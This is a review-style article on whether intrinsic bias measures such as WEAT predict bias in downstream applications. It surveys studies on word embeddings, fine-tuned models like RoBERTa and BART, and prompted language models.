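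Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) raised a concern about applications in their draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. It describes a crude program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word is, judged by its position in the embedding. European American names lie closer to pleasant words than African American names do, so a review would get a higher rating if the actors had European American names. The bias has to carry over in this program because the output is a sum of the associations that WEAT measures. Most programs learn from their own training data how to use the embedding's numbers, so they may not use an association that WEAT measures, or may pick up one that its four word lists don't cover.

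Other researchers nevertheless began to use WEAT as a predictor and treated a lower score as progress towards fairer applications. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call this "a somewhat muddy logical journey". They counted 34 papers in the main language and fairness conferences since January 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence-level version, and they knew of no research confirming that a lower score made applications less biased.

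### Hidden bias after debiasing

There were already reasons for doubt. A popular debiasing method, which Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues published in 2016, uses pairs such as "he" and "she" to find a "gender direction" in the embedding, then removes each neutral word's component along that direction. Afterwards "nurse" is equally close to "he" and "she", so a measure based on those two words shows no bias.

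Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender information remained after debiasing. They took the 500 words that had leaned most male before debiasing and the 500 that had leaned most female, and clustered the debiased words into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the words' former gender 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 formerly gendered words, and it predicted the gender of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before. With a second method, which debiases the embedding during training, the groups matched slightly less often (85.6%), but the classifier was more accurate (96.5%).

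Debiasing moves words relative to "he" and "she" but hardly moves them relative to each other. "Nurse" still lies near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", so a program that learns to score one of these words lower will probably score the others lower too. Whether WEAT detects the remaining bias depends on its word lists. The debiasing methods had addressed openly gendered words such as "girl" and "her", so Gonen and Goldberg ran the test with male and female names instead, and all three gender associations they tried were still statistically significant. They did not measure whether any application used the gender information that remained in the embeddings.

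Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, tested an application that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. They used about 397,000 biographies and 28 occupations, and measured the gap between women and men in the true positive rate, averaged over occupations.

| Embedding | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rate | Gender guessed from the program's internal representation |
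|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
| Debiased | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Strongly debiased | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

Standard debiasing widened the gap by almost a third. Prost and colleagues explain that about 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their faint, varied gender associations act as noise that obscures the clear signal from words like "she". Standard debiasing removes the gender component from neutral words but keeps it in gendered ones, which makes the signal easier to detect. The stronger version removes it from all words, including "he" and "she", and gives both words of a pair the same position. It narrowed the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. So debiasing can help an application, but removing the gender component only from neutral words can make the application worse.

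### An experiment on two tasks and two languages

A few debiased embeddings can show that the embedding score and the application's bias do not always change together. To find out how the two are related in general, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues needed many embeddings with different amounts of bias. They produced these by using debiasing methods to reduce bias and, in reverse, to increase it. They avoided methods based on the gender direction because Gonen and Goldberg's result led them to expect that those methods would lower WEAT scores without affecting applications.

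One of their two methods changes the text before training. To reduce bias, they deleted some sentences that fit a stereotype, such as one about a woman who is a talented housekeeper. To increase it, they deleted sentences that go against one, such as the same sentence about a man. They never removed more than 5% of the text. The other method, Attract-Repel, changes a finished embedding by pulling chosen pairs of words together and pushing others apart. Pulling "she" towards "analyst" and away from "housekeeper" reduces bias, and doing the opposite increases it. They checked that both methods changed which words clustered together.

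They applied the methods to two kinds of embedding, word2vec and fastText, and trained a separate program on each result, keeping the embedding fixed while the program learned. This gave them hundreds of trained models for the following tasks:

- **English coreference resolution.** The test, WinoBias, consists of sentences about people in various jobs. In half of them the pronoun fits the stereotype for the job it refers to, and in the other half it doesn't. The measure of bias is how much better the program does on the stereotypical half.
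- **English hate speech detection.** The measure is the difference in performance between abusive tweets aimed at men and at women. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues labelled the targets by hand.
- **Spanish hate speech detection.** They made one comparison for tweets aimed at women and another for tweets aimed at migrants.

For each task, they correlated the gap in precision and the gap in recall separately with the WEAT effect size. In English they used three WEAT tests, which measure how men and women are associated with careers versus family, mathematics versus the arts, and science versus the arts. If WEAT were a reliable predictor, every comparison should have shown a clear positive correlation.

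| Task | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive for both precision and recall | Not significant |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall; for recall, positive with Attract-Repel and negative with edited text | Same pattern, somewhat stronger |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Moderate negative for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | None overall; negative for precision in some conditions | None overall; positive for recall with edited text only |

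The English hate speech result is the biggest problem for anyone who uses WEAT to check debiasing. Lowering the WEAT score moved the recall gap in one direction if the developer edited the text and in the opposite direction if the developer adjusted the finished embedding, and the two trends cancelled out in the combined data. The precision gap before any changes also depended on the embedding. Precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women in programs built on fastText, but 4 points lower for hate speech aimed at men in programs built on word2vec.

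### Why the correlations were so uneven

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected coreference to give the clearest result, and it did. WinoBias and WEAT both concern gender and careers, so an embedding that places female words nearer to career words directly helps the program link "she" with a farmer or a chief executive. It is much harder to say what WEAT should predict for hate speech, because a link between women and family gives no obvious reason for a program to miss abuse aimed at women rather than abuse aimed at men.

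They attribute the difference between the two embeddings to the way fastText builds words out of smaller pieces. Its numbers for "childish" include those for "child", "ish" and every other short run of letters in the word. Changing one word therefore also changes others that share some of its pieces, which makes the effect of debiasing hard to predict.

In Spanish word embeddings, nouns of the same grammatical gender lie closer together regardless of meaning. An earlier Spanish translation of WEAT gave misleading results because its nouns for science and art, such as *ciencia* (science) and *novela* (novel), were almost all feminine. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wrote new lists with masculine and feminine forms of each word, such as *científico* and *científica*. They also had to write a test for bias against migrants, based on first names, which are rare in tweets. With only one test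 for each kind of bias, they had fewer data points than in English, and they think the positive result for migrants is probably noise. The Spanish experiments are weak evidence of a negative relationship, and they do not support the idea that WEAT works across languages.

Their advice was to keep WEAT for studying human texts and to test applications directly. They also thought more complex models were unlikely to give a better result. Later tests on BERT-type models have had mixed results, according to *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025).

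### Measuring the same bias twice

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, doubted that the two measures were as well matched as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues believed. One WEAT test measures whether boys are associated with mathematics and girls with the arts, while WinoBias tests for the stereotype that doctors are men and secretaries are women. Both are about gender, but an embedding could easily have one bias without the other.

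They repeated the English experiments with word lists taken from the application tests themselves. For coreference, the target words were the stereotypically male and female jobs in WinoBias, and the attribute words were "he" and "him" versus "she" and "her". For hate speech, they searched the tweets for words typical of hateful and harmless messages and of each group. They also added a comparison between tweets that sounded White and ones that sounded African American. They made 45 embeddings with different degrees of bias, more than doubling the number of points in each correlation, and used rank correlation.

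| Application test | WEAT with matched words | WEAT with standard words |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

For coreference, matching the words turned almost no correlation into a very strong one, both for word2vec and for fastText (between 0.88 and 0.91 for fastText). Building words out of smaller pieces, as fastText does, therefore doesn't stop WEAT from predicting bias in this task, and mismatched words now look like the better explanation for the earlier failure. With the standard lists, Katô and Miyao did not find the moderate correlation for word2vec that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had reported, which suggests that that correlation depended on details of the set-up.

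However, they used the matched words both to measure bias and, along with the words' near neighbours in another embedding, to choose which words to make more or less biased. In the matched experiments they moved the WinoBias job words towards or away from "he" and "she", while in the others they mostly moved words for careers, school subjects and family. The strong correlation may therefore owe as much to altering more relevant words as to testing more relevant words. It shows that WEAT can track bias in coreference when someone deliberately alters the relevant words, but it is weaker evidence that WEAT could rank embeddings that differ for ordinary reasons, such as the text they were trained on.

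Matching the words did not make the association test a good predictor of bias in hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao predicted in advance the direction of each correlation for precision and recall. For instance, if an embedding links African American words with hateful ones, the program should flag more harmless tweets by African Americans, which lowers precision for that group, and also catch more of their hateful tweets, which raises recall. All eight correlations with matched words run in the predicted direction, but they are small, and only one is statistically significant. There may be a real effect, but it is too weak to be useful to a developer.

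Katô and Miyao suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. In WinoBias, a model chooses which of two jobs a pronoun refers to, a task close to what WEAT measures. Whether a tweet is hateful depends on the whole message, and a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, which can encode a social association without using it when the task supplies better evidence. This can't fully explain the difference, because the correlation was just as strong for WinoBias sentences in which grammar determines the answer. But a correlation doesn't measure the size of the gap, and the grammatical clues may still have made it smaller.

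A program can also be biased when its embedding scores zero on WEAT, even if the two measures correlate strongly. When WEAT with matched words was zero, the coreference program still had an F1 score about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences than on the others. One likely source is the program's own training text, from which it can learn to link doctors with men even if the embedding doesn't. WEAT also averages over many jobs, so opposite biases in two of them can cancel out. Katô and Miyao warn developers not to use WEAT in place of WinoBias for this reason.

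Matching the words to the task also removes much of the association test's appeal. Someone who releases an embedding for general use doesn't know which programs others will build with it, so can't choose the right words for each. A developer who knows the task can choose suitable words, but Katô and Miyao took theirs from the test data, and anyone who has that data can test the program directly. Training one of Katô and Miyao's coreference programs took about an hour and a quarter on a single graphics processor.

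## Fine-tuned language models: does bias in the pretrained model carry over?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues kept their word embeddings fixed while training the models that used them, but fine-tuning changes the pretrained model's weights. Bias from pretraining could remain, or training on the new data could remove it.

Many developers fine-tune the same few pretrained models. If bias carries over, the company that trains the original model can reduce it once for all of them. Otherwise, a low bias score for the pretrained model is little help, and each developer has to test their own system.

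### The bias transfer hypothesis

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) define the "bias transfer hypothesis" as the view that stereotypes learned in pretraining carry over into fine-tuned systems, where they can do further harm. They trace it to warnings in early research on word embeddings, including work by Caliskan and colleagues. They also describe a weaker version, taken from a 2021 report by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, that the pretrained model determines most of the downstream harm.

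To test the hypothesis, they changed the bias in RoBERTa, a pretrained model released in 2019 with 125 million weights. They then fine-tuned it for two tasks and checked whether the fine-tuned systems changed too.

The first task was to predict a person's occupation from a biography, as in Prost and colleagues' experiment. Steed and colleagues removed pronouns from the biographies, so only other words, such as "mother", could indicate gender. Their downstream measure was the true positive rate for people whose biographies originally used "she", divided by the rate for people whose biographies used "he". If the model correctly classifies 60% of female surgeons and 78% of male surgeons, the ratio for surgeons is 0.77.

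The upstream measure for this task comes from RoBERTa before fine-tuning. It compares the probabilities of sentences such as "She is a surgeon" and "He is a surgeon":

upstream bias = log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he)

Here *p* is the probability of the sentence and π is its probability when the occupation is hidden. Dividing by π corrects for one pronoun being more common than the other. A positive result means RoBERTa links the occupation with "she".

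In the second task, the model decides whether a comment from Wikipedia's discussion pages is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away. The dataset has just under 130,000 comments, and the bias measures cover 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim". For each term, the downstream measure is the share of harmless comments mentioning it that the model wrongly calls toxic, divided by the same share for all harmless comments. (The formula printed in the paper instead gives the share of toxic comments that the model misses, which is apparently a mistake.) For the upstream measure, RoBERTa fills in the last word of short sentences about, for example, a gay friend or a Muslim parent, and a second model rates how negative its 20 most likely words are.

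### Changing the pretrained model

With an unmodified RoBERTa, upstream and downstream bias were correlated, as the bias transfer hypothesis predicts. The correlation was 0.43 across the 28 occupations and 0.59 across the 50 identity terms.

Steed and colleagues then tried four interventions. First, they started from random weights instead of pretrained ones. Second, they added random noise to RoBERTa's word embeddings. Third, they applied SentDebias, which estimates which directions in the embeddings encode gender and subtracts them. Fourth, they kept the pretrained RoBERTa unchanged and altered the fine-tuning data, either by balancing the pronouns within each occupation or by deleting comments that mention identity terms.

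The table shows how closely the bias after each change matched the bias of the unmodified model. A figure near 1 means that the bias was still worst for the same occupations or terms.

| Change | Task | Match in upstream bias | Match in downstream bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | Biographies | −0.08 | 0.93 |
| Gaussian noise | Biographies | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Uniform noise | Biographies | 0.90 | 0.67 |
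| SentDebias at 50 times its normal strength | Biographies | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Pronouns balanced in the fine-tuning data | Biographies | Model unchanged | 0.94 |
| No pretraining | Comments | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | Comments | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Uniform noise | Comments | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| All mentions of identity terms deleted | Comments | Model unchanged | 0.93 |
| All mentions deleted and no pretraining | Comments | 0.30 | 0.09 |

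Without pretraining, the upstream pattern of bias across occupations was completely different, but the downstream pattern was almost the same. In the biography experiments, uniform noise changed the upstream pattern least and the downstream pattern most.

These correlations show only that the pattern survived, but the gaps in the biography task also shrank little. At every strength of SentDebias, the model was about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. In the comment task, adding noise or skipping pretraining moved the median bias slightly towards zero, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not fall and in some cases grew.

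The results without pretraining are weaker evidence on comments than on biographies. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4% on biographies, but from 94.3% to 67.4% on comments. A classifier that is wrong about a third of the time may differ from the original for many reasons besides bias.

### Correlation from a shared cause

Bias in a pretrained model can be correlated with bias in its fine-tuned version even if none carries over. RoBERTa's pretraining text links nurses with women, and most of the nurses in the fine-tuning biographies are women, so a model can learn the same stereotype separately from each dataset. If the correlation arises only in this way, changing the bias in the pretrained model would not change the bias in the fine-tuned one.

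To separate the two sources, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression, which estimates how the downstream measure changes with one factor while the others stay fixed:

log(true positive ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × share of "she" biographies + adjustments for the model and test sentence

The share of biographies in an occupation that use "she" is a proxy for bias in the fine-tuning data. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the true positive ratio was 6.5% higher. Bias in the pretrained model mattered much less. Lowering it by 0.3, as SentDebias did for nurses, was associated with a rise of only 0.5% in the ratio.

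The estimates for the unmodified model show the shared cause most clearly. When upstream bias was the only factor in the regression, its coefficient was positive (0.043). When the regression also included the share of "she" biographies, the coefficient became negative (−0.068). So among occupations with similar shares of "she" biographies, women did no better in those that RoBERTa linked more closely with "she". The original correlation arose because RoBERTa linked "she" with the occupations in which most biographies were women's.

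Steed and colleagues give the same explanation for the comments, but their estimates support it less well. When the share of a term's mentions that were toxic was 10 percentage points higher in the fine-tuning data, the false positive rate was 6.3% higher. An increase of one standard deviation in upstream bias was associated with a 3.7% rise. But in the unmodified model, controlling for the fine-tuning data hardly changed the coefficient for upstream bias, which went from 0.57 to 0.59. A shared cause, at least as they measured it, therefore does not explain the correlation for comments.

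### Rebalancing the fine-tuning data

Balancing the fine-tuning data by gender hardly changed the pattern of bias in the biography task. Steed and colleagues discarded biographies until each occupation had as many with "she" as with "he", and the resulting pattern had a correlation of 0.94 with the original. The fine-tuning data may still be a source of the bias, because the share of women is only a proxy for bias in the data. Balancing it does not alter how the remaining biographies describe women and men, just as balancing photographs by gender left other cues in the pictures.

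The comment task shows more clearly what pretraining contributes. Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term, so the model could no longer learn from the fine-tuning data that "gay" is a sign of toxicity. The fine-tuned model still had nearly the same biases (0.93). They suspect the model had learned from web text in which people use "gay" as an insult. The pattern disappeared (0.09) only when they both deleted these comments and skipped pretraining.

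Some bias carries over from pretraining, but an experiment that changes only the pretrained model can miss it. The pretraining text and the fine-tuning comments contain similar prejudices, and either alone is enough to produce much of the same bias. Even a few mentions of a term in the fine-tuning data gave a model without pretraining the same biases as the pretrained one. A developer who cleans up one source may therefore see little improvement, even though that source contributed to the bias.

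In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) also fine-tuned RoBERTa on the biographies, but rebalancing worked better for them. They measured the correlation between an occupation's share of women and its gap in true positive rates. Balancing the data by discarding biographies reduced this correlation from 0.76 to 0.32. One possible reason for the difference is that they left the pronouns in, so balancing could weaken an obvious signal that Steed and colleagues had already removed.

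The improvement was also superficial, because the rest of the model had kept the information about gender. When Orgad and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which turns the model's internal representation into a choice of occupation, the correlation rose again to 0.70. This risk was already visible in an intrinsic measure of how easily a small classifier could learn to predict gender from the internal representation. The score was 4.1 for the ordinary model and 3.6 for the one trained on balanced data, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing names and gendered words from the biographies reduced it to 1.7. A version of WEAT adapted to language models gave all three models almost the same score.

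### Choosing between pretrained models

A developer choosing between pretrained models wants to know whether the one with the lower bias score will make a fairer system. The correlations across occupations can't be used to predict this, because they come from a single model. Several other teams compared scores across models.

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) measured how unevenly 19 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, treated groups defined by gender, race or religion. They used two intrinsic tests, then measured the models' bias in toxicity detection, hate speech detection and text generation. The 24 correlations between the intrinsic and task results ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and 13 were negative.

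Part of the problem was that the tests measured different things. One intrinsic test used pleasant and unpleasant words, while most of the tasks concerned toxicity. When Cao and colleagues replaced those words with toxic and non-toxic ones, eight of the nine correlations with toxicity measures rose. For gender, the correlation with toxicity in generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Most of the others remained too weak to be statistically significant.

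In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) found that the data used for the intrinsic measure can matter just as much. They again used the models fine-tuned on biographies and the score for how easily a classifier can extract gender. When they computed the score on the biographies, it explained more than half of the variation (r² = 0.567) in one downstream measure, the difference between women and men in how reliable the model's predictions are. When they computed it for the same models on sentences from WinoBias, the coreference test, it explained almost none of that variation (r² = 0.025).

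Matching the measure to the task therefore helps here, as it did in Katô and Miyao's coreference experiments, but it again requires the task's data.

Downstream measures depend on the test data too. Orgad and Belinkov correlated each occupation's gap in precision with its share of women. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set and −0.89 on one with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. An intrinsic score could therefore predict bias correctly on one test set and predict the opposite on the other.

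Even small changes in wording affect some intrinsic measures. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) placed words in sentences meant to add no meaning, such as "There is the ..." and "The ... is there." Bias scores from these two sentences had a slight negative correlation. The team also fine-tuned five models on the biographies and compared the results with several intrinsic measures. Some were strongly related to downstream bias and others, such as CrowS-Pairs, much less so. With only five models, a correlation as high as 0.8 would occur by chance about one time in ten. Delobelle and colleagues advise developers to also test for bias on the task itself.

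In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) took seven pretrained models and made three debiased versions of each, for 28 models in all. They compared three intrinsic measures with bias in three tasks: predicting occupations, rating how similar two sentences are, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The nine rank correlations ranged from −0.20 to 0.53, and only two were statistically significant. When they took the intrinsic measures again after fine-tuning, only one correlation was significant.

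The debiasing methods lowered the intrinsic bias scores, but downstream bias tended to rise in two of the three tasks. It fell in the sentence similarity task, which had only 5,700 training examples, compared with 251,000 for the occupation task and 392,700 for the third task. Kaneko and colleagues think the short training gave the models less chance to relearn bias. When they measured downstream bias every 500 training steps, it grew as fine-tuning went on in both the original and the debiased models.

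They describe two ways in which fine-tuning data can teach a model bias. The text may be skewed. For example, the data for judging whether one sentence follows from another contained about 140,000 masculine words and 56,000 feminine ones. The labels can also be biased when the text is not. "A nurse is walking" and "A woman is walking" are harmless sentences, but labeling the second as following from the first teaches the model that nurses are women.

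### When mitigation survives fine-tuning

Other experiments suggest that the effect of an early intervention can last. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) reports fine-tuning RoBERTa twice, first with a method for reducing bias and then in the ordinary way on new data. In the hate speech experiments, the method penalised the model if deleting a word such as "Muslim" changed its prediction.

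They used posts from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The table gives one of their bias scores, which adds up how far the false positive rate for each identity term lies from the overall rate. A lower score means less bias.

| Training | Gab, then other posts from Gab | Gab, then Stormfront | Stormfront, then Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second round only | 21.5 | 11.5 | 20.0 |
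| Both rounds, no bias reduction | 17.7 | 8.3 | 14.0 |
| Both rounds, bias reduction in the first | 10.0 | 6.9 | 12.2 |
| Second round only, with bias reduction | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

When both rounds used Gab, most of the improvement came from the bias reduction. When the second round used a different dataset, most of the improvement came from the extra round of training, and the gain from bias reduction was no larger than the variation between runs. Reducing bias in the final round worked best in all three cases.

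For dialect, reducing bias in an earlier round of fine-tuning worked better than doing so in the final round. RoBERTa fine-tuned in one round wrongly flagged 21.2% of tweets in African American English, assuming all the test tweets were harmless. Reducing bias in an earlier round on another dataset cut this to 18.8%, while using the same method in the final round raised it to 22.5%. For gender, an earlier round on biographies widened the gap in coreference resolution between stereotypical and other sentences from 8.0 points to 10.5. Reducing bias in that round narrowed the gap to 9.3 points, still wider than without the earlier round.

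Kaneko and colleagues object that Jin and colleagues used only one pretrained model and only two datasets about gender. The objection about the model is fair, but Jin and colleagues also used four datasets covering identity terms and dialect, and they concluded only that the effect partly survives.

Differences between the debiasing methods help reconcile these findings with Steed and colleagues'. SentDebias changes how RoBERTa represents words in general, whereas Jin and colleagues' method changes how the model uses identity terms when it classifies a post. The second round then trains the model for a similar task. Jin and colleagues also found that by the end of the first round, training had little tendency to increase the model's reliance on those terms, which may be why the second round did not restore that reliance.

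### Nationality bias in summaries

The best evidence that pretraining bias reaches a finished system comes from text summarisation. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) replaced each person's name in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies with one from another country, leaving the rest of the text, including the nationality, unchanged. In one example, a French sprinter was given a Japanese name, and the summary incorrectly listed his birthplace as Tokyo.

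When a name in the text was replaced, summaries by BART, a pretrained model fine-tuned on news summaries, sometimes gave the nationality suggested by the new name instead of the one in the text. This happened in 27.1% of summaries for Asian names, 13.1% for European names, 3.7% for African names and 2.8% for names from the Americas.

The intrinsic measure was how often the pretrained model, given a person's name, completed a sentence about their citizenship with the country associated with that name. BART did so 71% of the time for Asian names and 14% for names from the Americas. Across 15 countries, the rank correlation between this measure and the errors in summaries was about 0.8. The correlation was about the same for a second model, PEGASUS, which made far fewer errors because it mostly copies phrases from the original text.

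Changes to fine-tuning affected how many errors BART made but not which nationalities they involved. Training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model reduced the overall error rate from 12.9% to 6.7%. Fine-tuning on two other collections of news articles also reduced errors, but the correlations with the intrinsic measure were even higher, at 0.91 and 0.94.

Ladhak and colleagues did not alter the link between names and countries in the pretrained model, so they can't rule out a shared cause. News articles could teach the same link during fine-tuning. But pretraining is the more likely source, because the pattern was the same with all three sets of articles and the errors contradict the text the model was summarising. The intrinsic measure was unusually close to the task, since it tested the same link between names and nationalities that produced the errors.

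Studies of other models have also found that bias carries over. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) reports that biases of pretrained image models reappear after further training on a new task. In *The Birth of Bias* (2022), changing the gender bias in the input embeddings of an LSTM, an older kind of language model, changed its downstream bias. Feng, Park and Tsvetkov (2023) describe research that traced political bias from pretraining text into language models and then into their detection of hate speech and misinformation.

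### Evidence from newer models

The language models in these experiments are old and small by today's standards. The largest that Cao and colleagues tested had 2.7 billion parameters, and none had the post-training that turns a language model into an assistant. Many developers now write prompts instead of fine-tuning, so bias enters the task in a different way.

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* extends the question to three open models from 2024, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3. Mina Arzaghi and colleagues asked each model questions such as who often has difficulty paying back a loan, and compared the probabilities of "women" and "men" as answers. They then trained the models to make the two probabilities more equal, with a penalty for changing their answers to neutral prompts. Afterwards, they used the models to classify people in datasets about credit, employment and income,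 both by fine-tuning the models and by feeding their internal representations into a separate classifier.

When intrinsic bias was reduced, the gaps between women and men also shrank in most settings, without a significant loss of accuracy. This is a better result for upstream mitigation than Steed and colleagues found with RoBERTa. The newer models may explain the difference, but so may the choice of questions, which were about money, like the credit and income tasks. Combining the method with changes to the gender in the task's existing training examples reduced the gaps further.

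## Prompted language models: why studies of bias transfer disagree

A prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged, so bias should be easier to trace back to the original model after prompting than after fine-tuning. But three studies of prompted models have reached results that seem to conflict.

| Study | Early and later measures | Cases compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Gender bias on the same sentences, before and after adding a prompt | 40 occupations, within each of four models | 0.94 or more |
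| Lum and colleagues | Gender bias in a short test and in longer, more realistic texts | Seven models | −0.39 to 0.57, average 0.12 |
| *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* | Links between surnames and social status, and the effect of surnames on decisions | Eight models | 0.20 |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study computes its correlation across, shown in the third column. A correlation across occupations measures something different from a correlation across models, and the same data can give a high figure for one and zero for the other.

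### The same sentences in two formats

Sivakumar and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had missed bias transfer because they measured the pretrained model in one way and the finished system in another. They therefore used a single measure throughout. Their material was WinoBias, the coreference test, which has 3,160 sentences about 20 mostly male and 20 mostly female occupations. In half of the sentences, grammar settles whom the pronoun refers to. In the other half, it could be either of two people. For each occupation they calculated:

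selection bias = how often the model picks the occupation when the pronoun is male − how often it does so when the pronoun is female

They measured this first from the model's word probabilities and then from its answers to a multiple-choice prompt. The two measurements had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. All four models had gone through instruction tuning, a part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The team also tested versions of Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B without instruction tuning, and the correlations were at least 0.96.

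Using one measure removes a common cause of low correlations, but it also makes high correlations more likely, because asking about the same sentences in two formats is more like repeating a test than predicting behaviour in a new task.

The choice of occupations also raises the correlation. Suppose that in both formats every mostly male job scores between 0.3 and 0.5, every mostly female job scores between −0.3 and −0.5, and the order within each group is random. The correlation would be about 0.98, even though scores in the first format would not predict which of two mostly male jobs leans further male in the second. The real figures are therefore strong evidence that the model still associates carpenters with men and nurses with women after prompting, but weaker evidence about finer differences.

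Some of the team's other correlations use very few cases. For age, they compared two groups, "old" and "non-old", over five runs, using questions from the question-answering test BBQ. If the same group ranks higher in both formats and the runs vary little, the correlation must be close to 1, because two points always lie on a straight line. The reported 0.98 for age is therefore much weaker evidence than the same figure would be across 40 occupations.

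### Bedtime stories, user personas and language exercises

Lum and colleagues asked whether the model that looks least biased on a standard test is also the least biased in use. Developers compare models on such tests, as Anthropic did when it reported that Claude 2 did better on BBQ than Claude 1.

The standard test compares the probabilities of 11 male and 11 female words after openings such as "Accountant is". The team set it against three more realistic tasks:

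- a bedtime story about a child's future job
- a user persona, which is a short sketch of an imaginary customer that designers use when planning a product
- a short paragraph about a worker, for someone learning English

They call these evaluations RUTEd, for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects", because a bias in the output should plausibly affect someone. For example, designers who mostly imagine male customers may build products that suit women less well.

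Each model wrote at least 30 texts per task for each of the 40 WinoBias occupations. The team classed a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male. They then calculated three scores, averaging over occupations:

neutrality = mean of |p_male − p_female|

skew = mean of (p_male − p_female)

stereotype = mean of (p_stereotypical − p_anti-stereotypical)

Here *p* is a share of the texts, or a probability in the standard test. Despite its name, the neutrality score rises as a model becomes less neutral. Suppose a model describes 80% of carpenters as men and 80% of nurses as women. It scores 0.6 on neutrality, 0.6 on stereotype and zero on skew. A model that describes 80% of the people in each job as men also scores 0.6 on neutrality, but zero on stereotype and 0.6 on skew.

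The table gives the rank correlations between the standard test and each realistic task.

| Task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

These figures cover seven models. They exclude GPT-4 and Mixtral, which also wrote texts, because the team could not get the next-word probabilities that the standard test needs. With seven cases, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so even the 0.57 could be chance, and the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Results on the realistic tasks did not predict one another either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18 across all nine models.

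Lum and colleagues also considered how a developer would choose between models. Among three sizes of Llama-2, the 13-billion-parameter version did best on all three scores from the standard test. It also did best in three of the nine comparisons on realistic tasks, as expected from random choice. Among all seven models, the standard test and the realistic tasks had the same best model in none of the nine comparisons, which would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The first version of the study, from 2024, used WinoBias for the stereotype score, and choosing the best model by the standard tests again worked no better than chance.

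The counts of matching choices have a flaw that the correlations don't. For skew and stereotype, the team treated the lowest value as the least biased, even when it was negative. A model that made almost every worker a woman would therefore be ranked least biased on skew.

The tasks are also only partly realistic. The team wrote the prompts instead of drawing them from records of real use, and did not study the effects on readers. They advise a teacher who worries about gender in classroom examples to test the model on the exercises she plans to generate.

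### Chilean surnames

A model's associations can bias how its stories portray people. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (August 2026) tests whether they also affect who receives a good such as a job. The study used ten elite surnames, which cluster in Santiago's wealthy districts, ten common surnames, and ten that are rare but not elite. The rare surnames are a control, because elite surnames also tend to be unusual.

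The study measured association by having each model divide 100 points among levels of university prestige, or types of secondary school, for a person with a given surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, Claude Sonnet 5 gave them 54 more, and Llama 4 Maverick gave them 7 more. The difference between elite and common surnames was statistically significant in seven of the eight models, and the difference between elite and rare surnames was significant in all eight.

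The models also scored 192 invented files for university places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid. Each file appeared with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name, but was otherwise identical. The surname made almost no difference to the scores.

Failing to find an effect does not prove that it is small, so the study added equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect larger than a preset limit of 0.10 standard deviations. Five models passed, including Gemini and Claude. The results for GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano were too imprecise to pass. Llama 4 Maverick favoured elite surnames by 0.095 standard deviations, just under the limit but too uncertain to pass, although its association was among the weakest.

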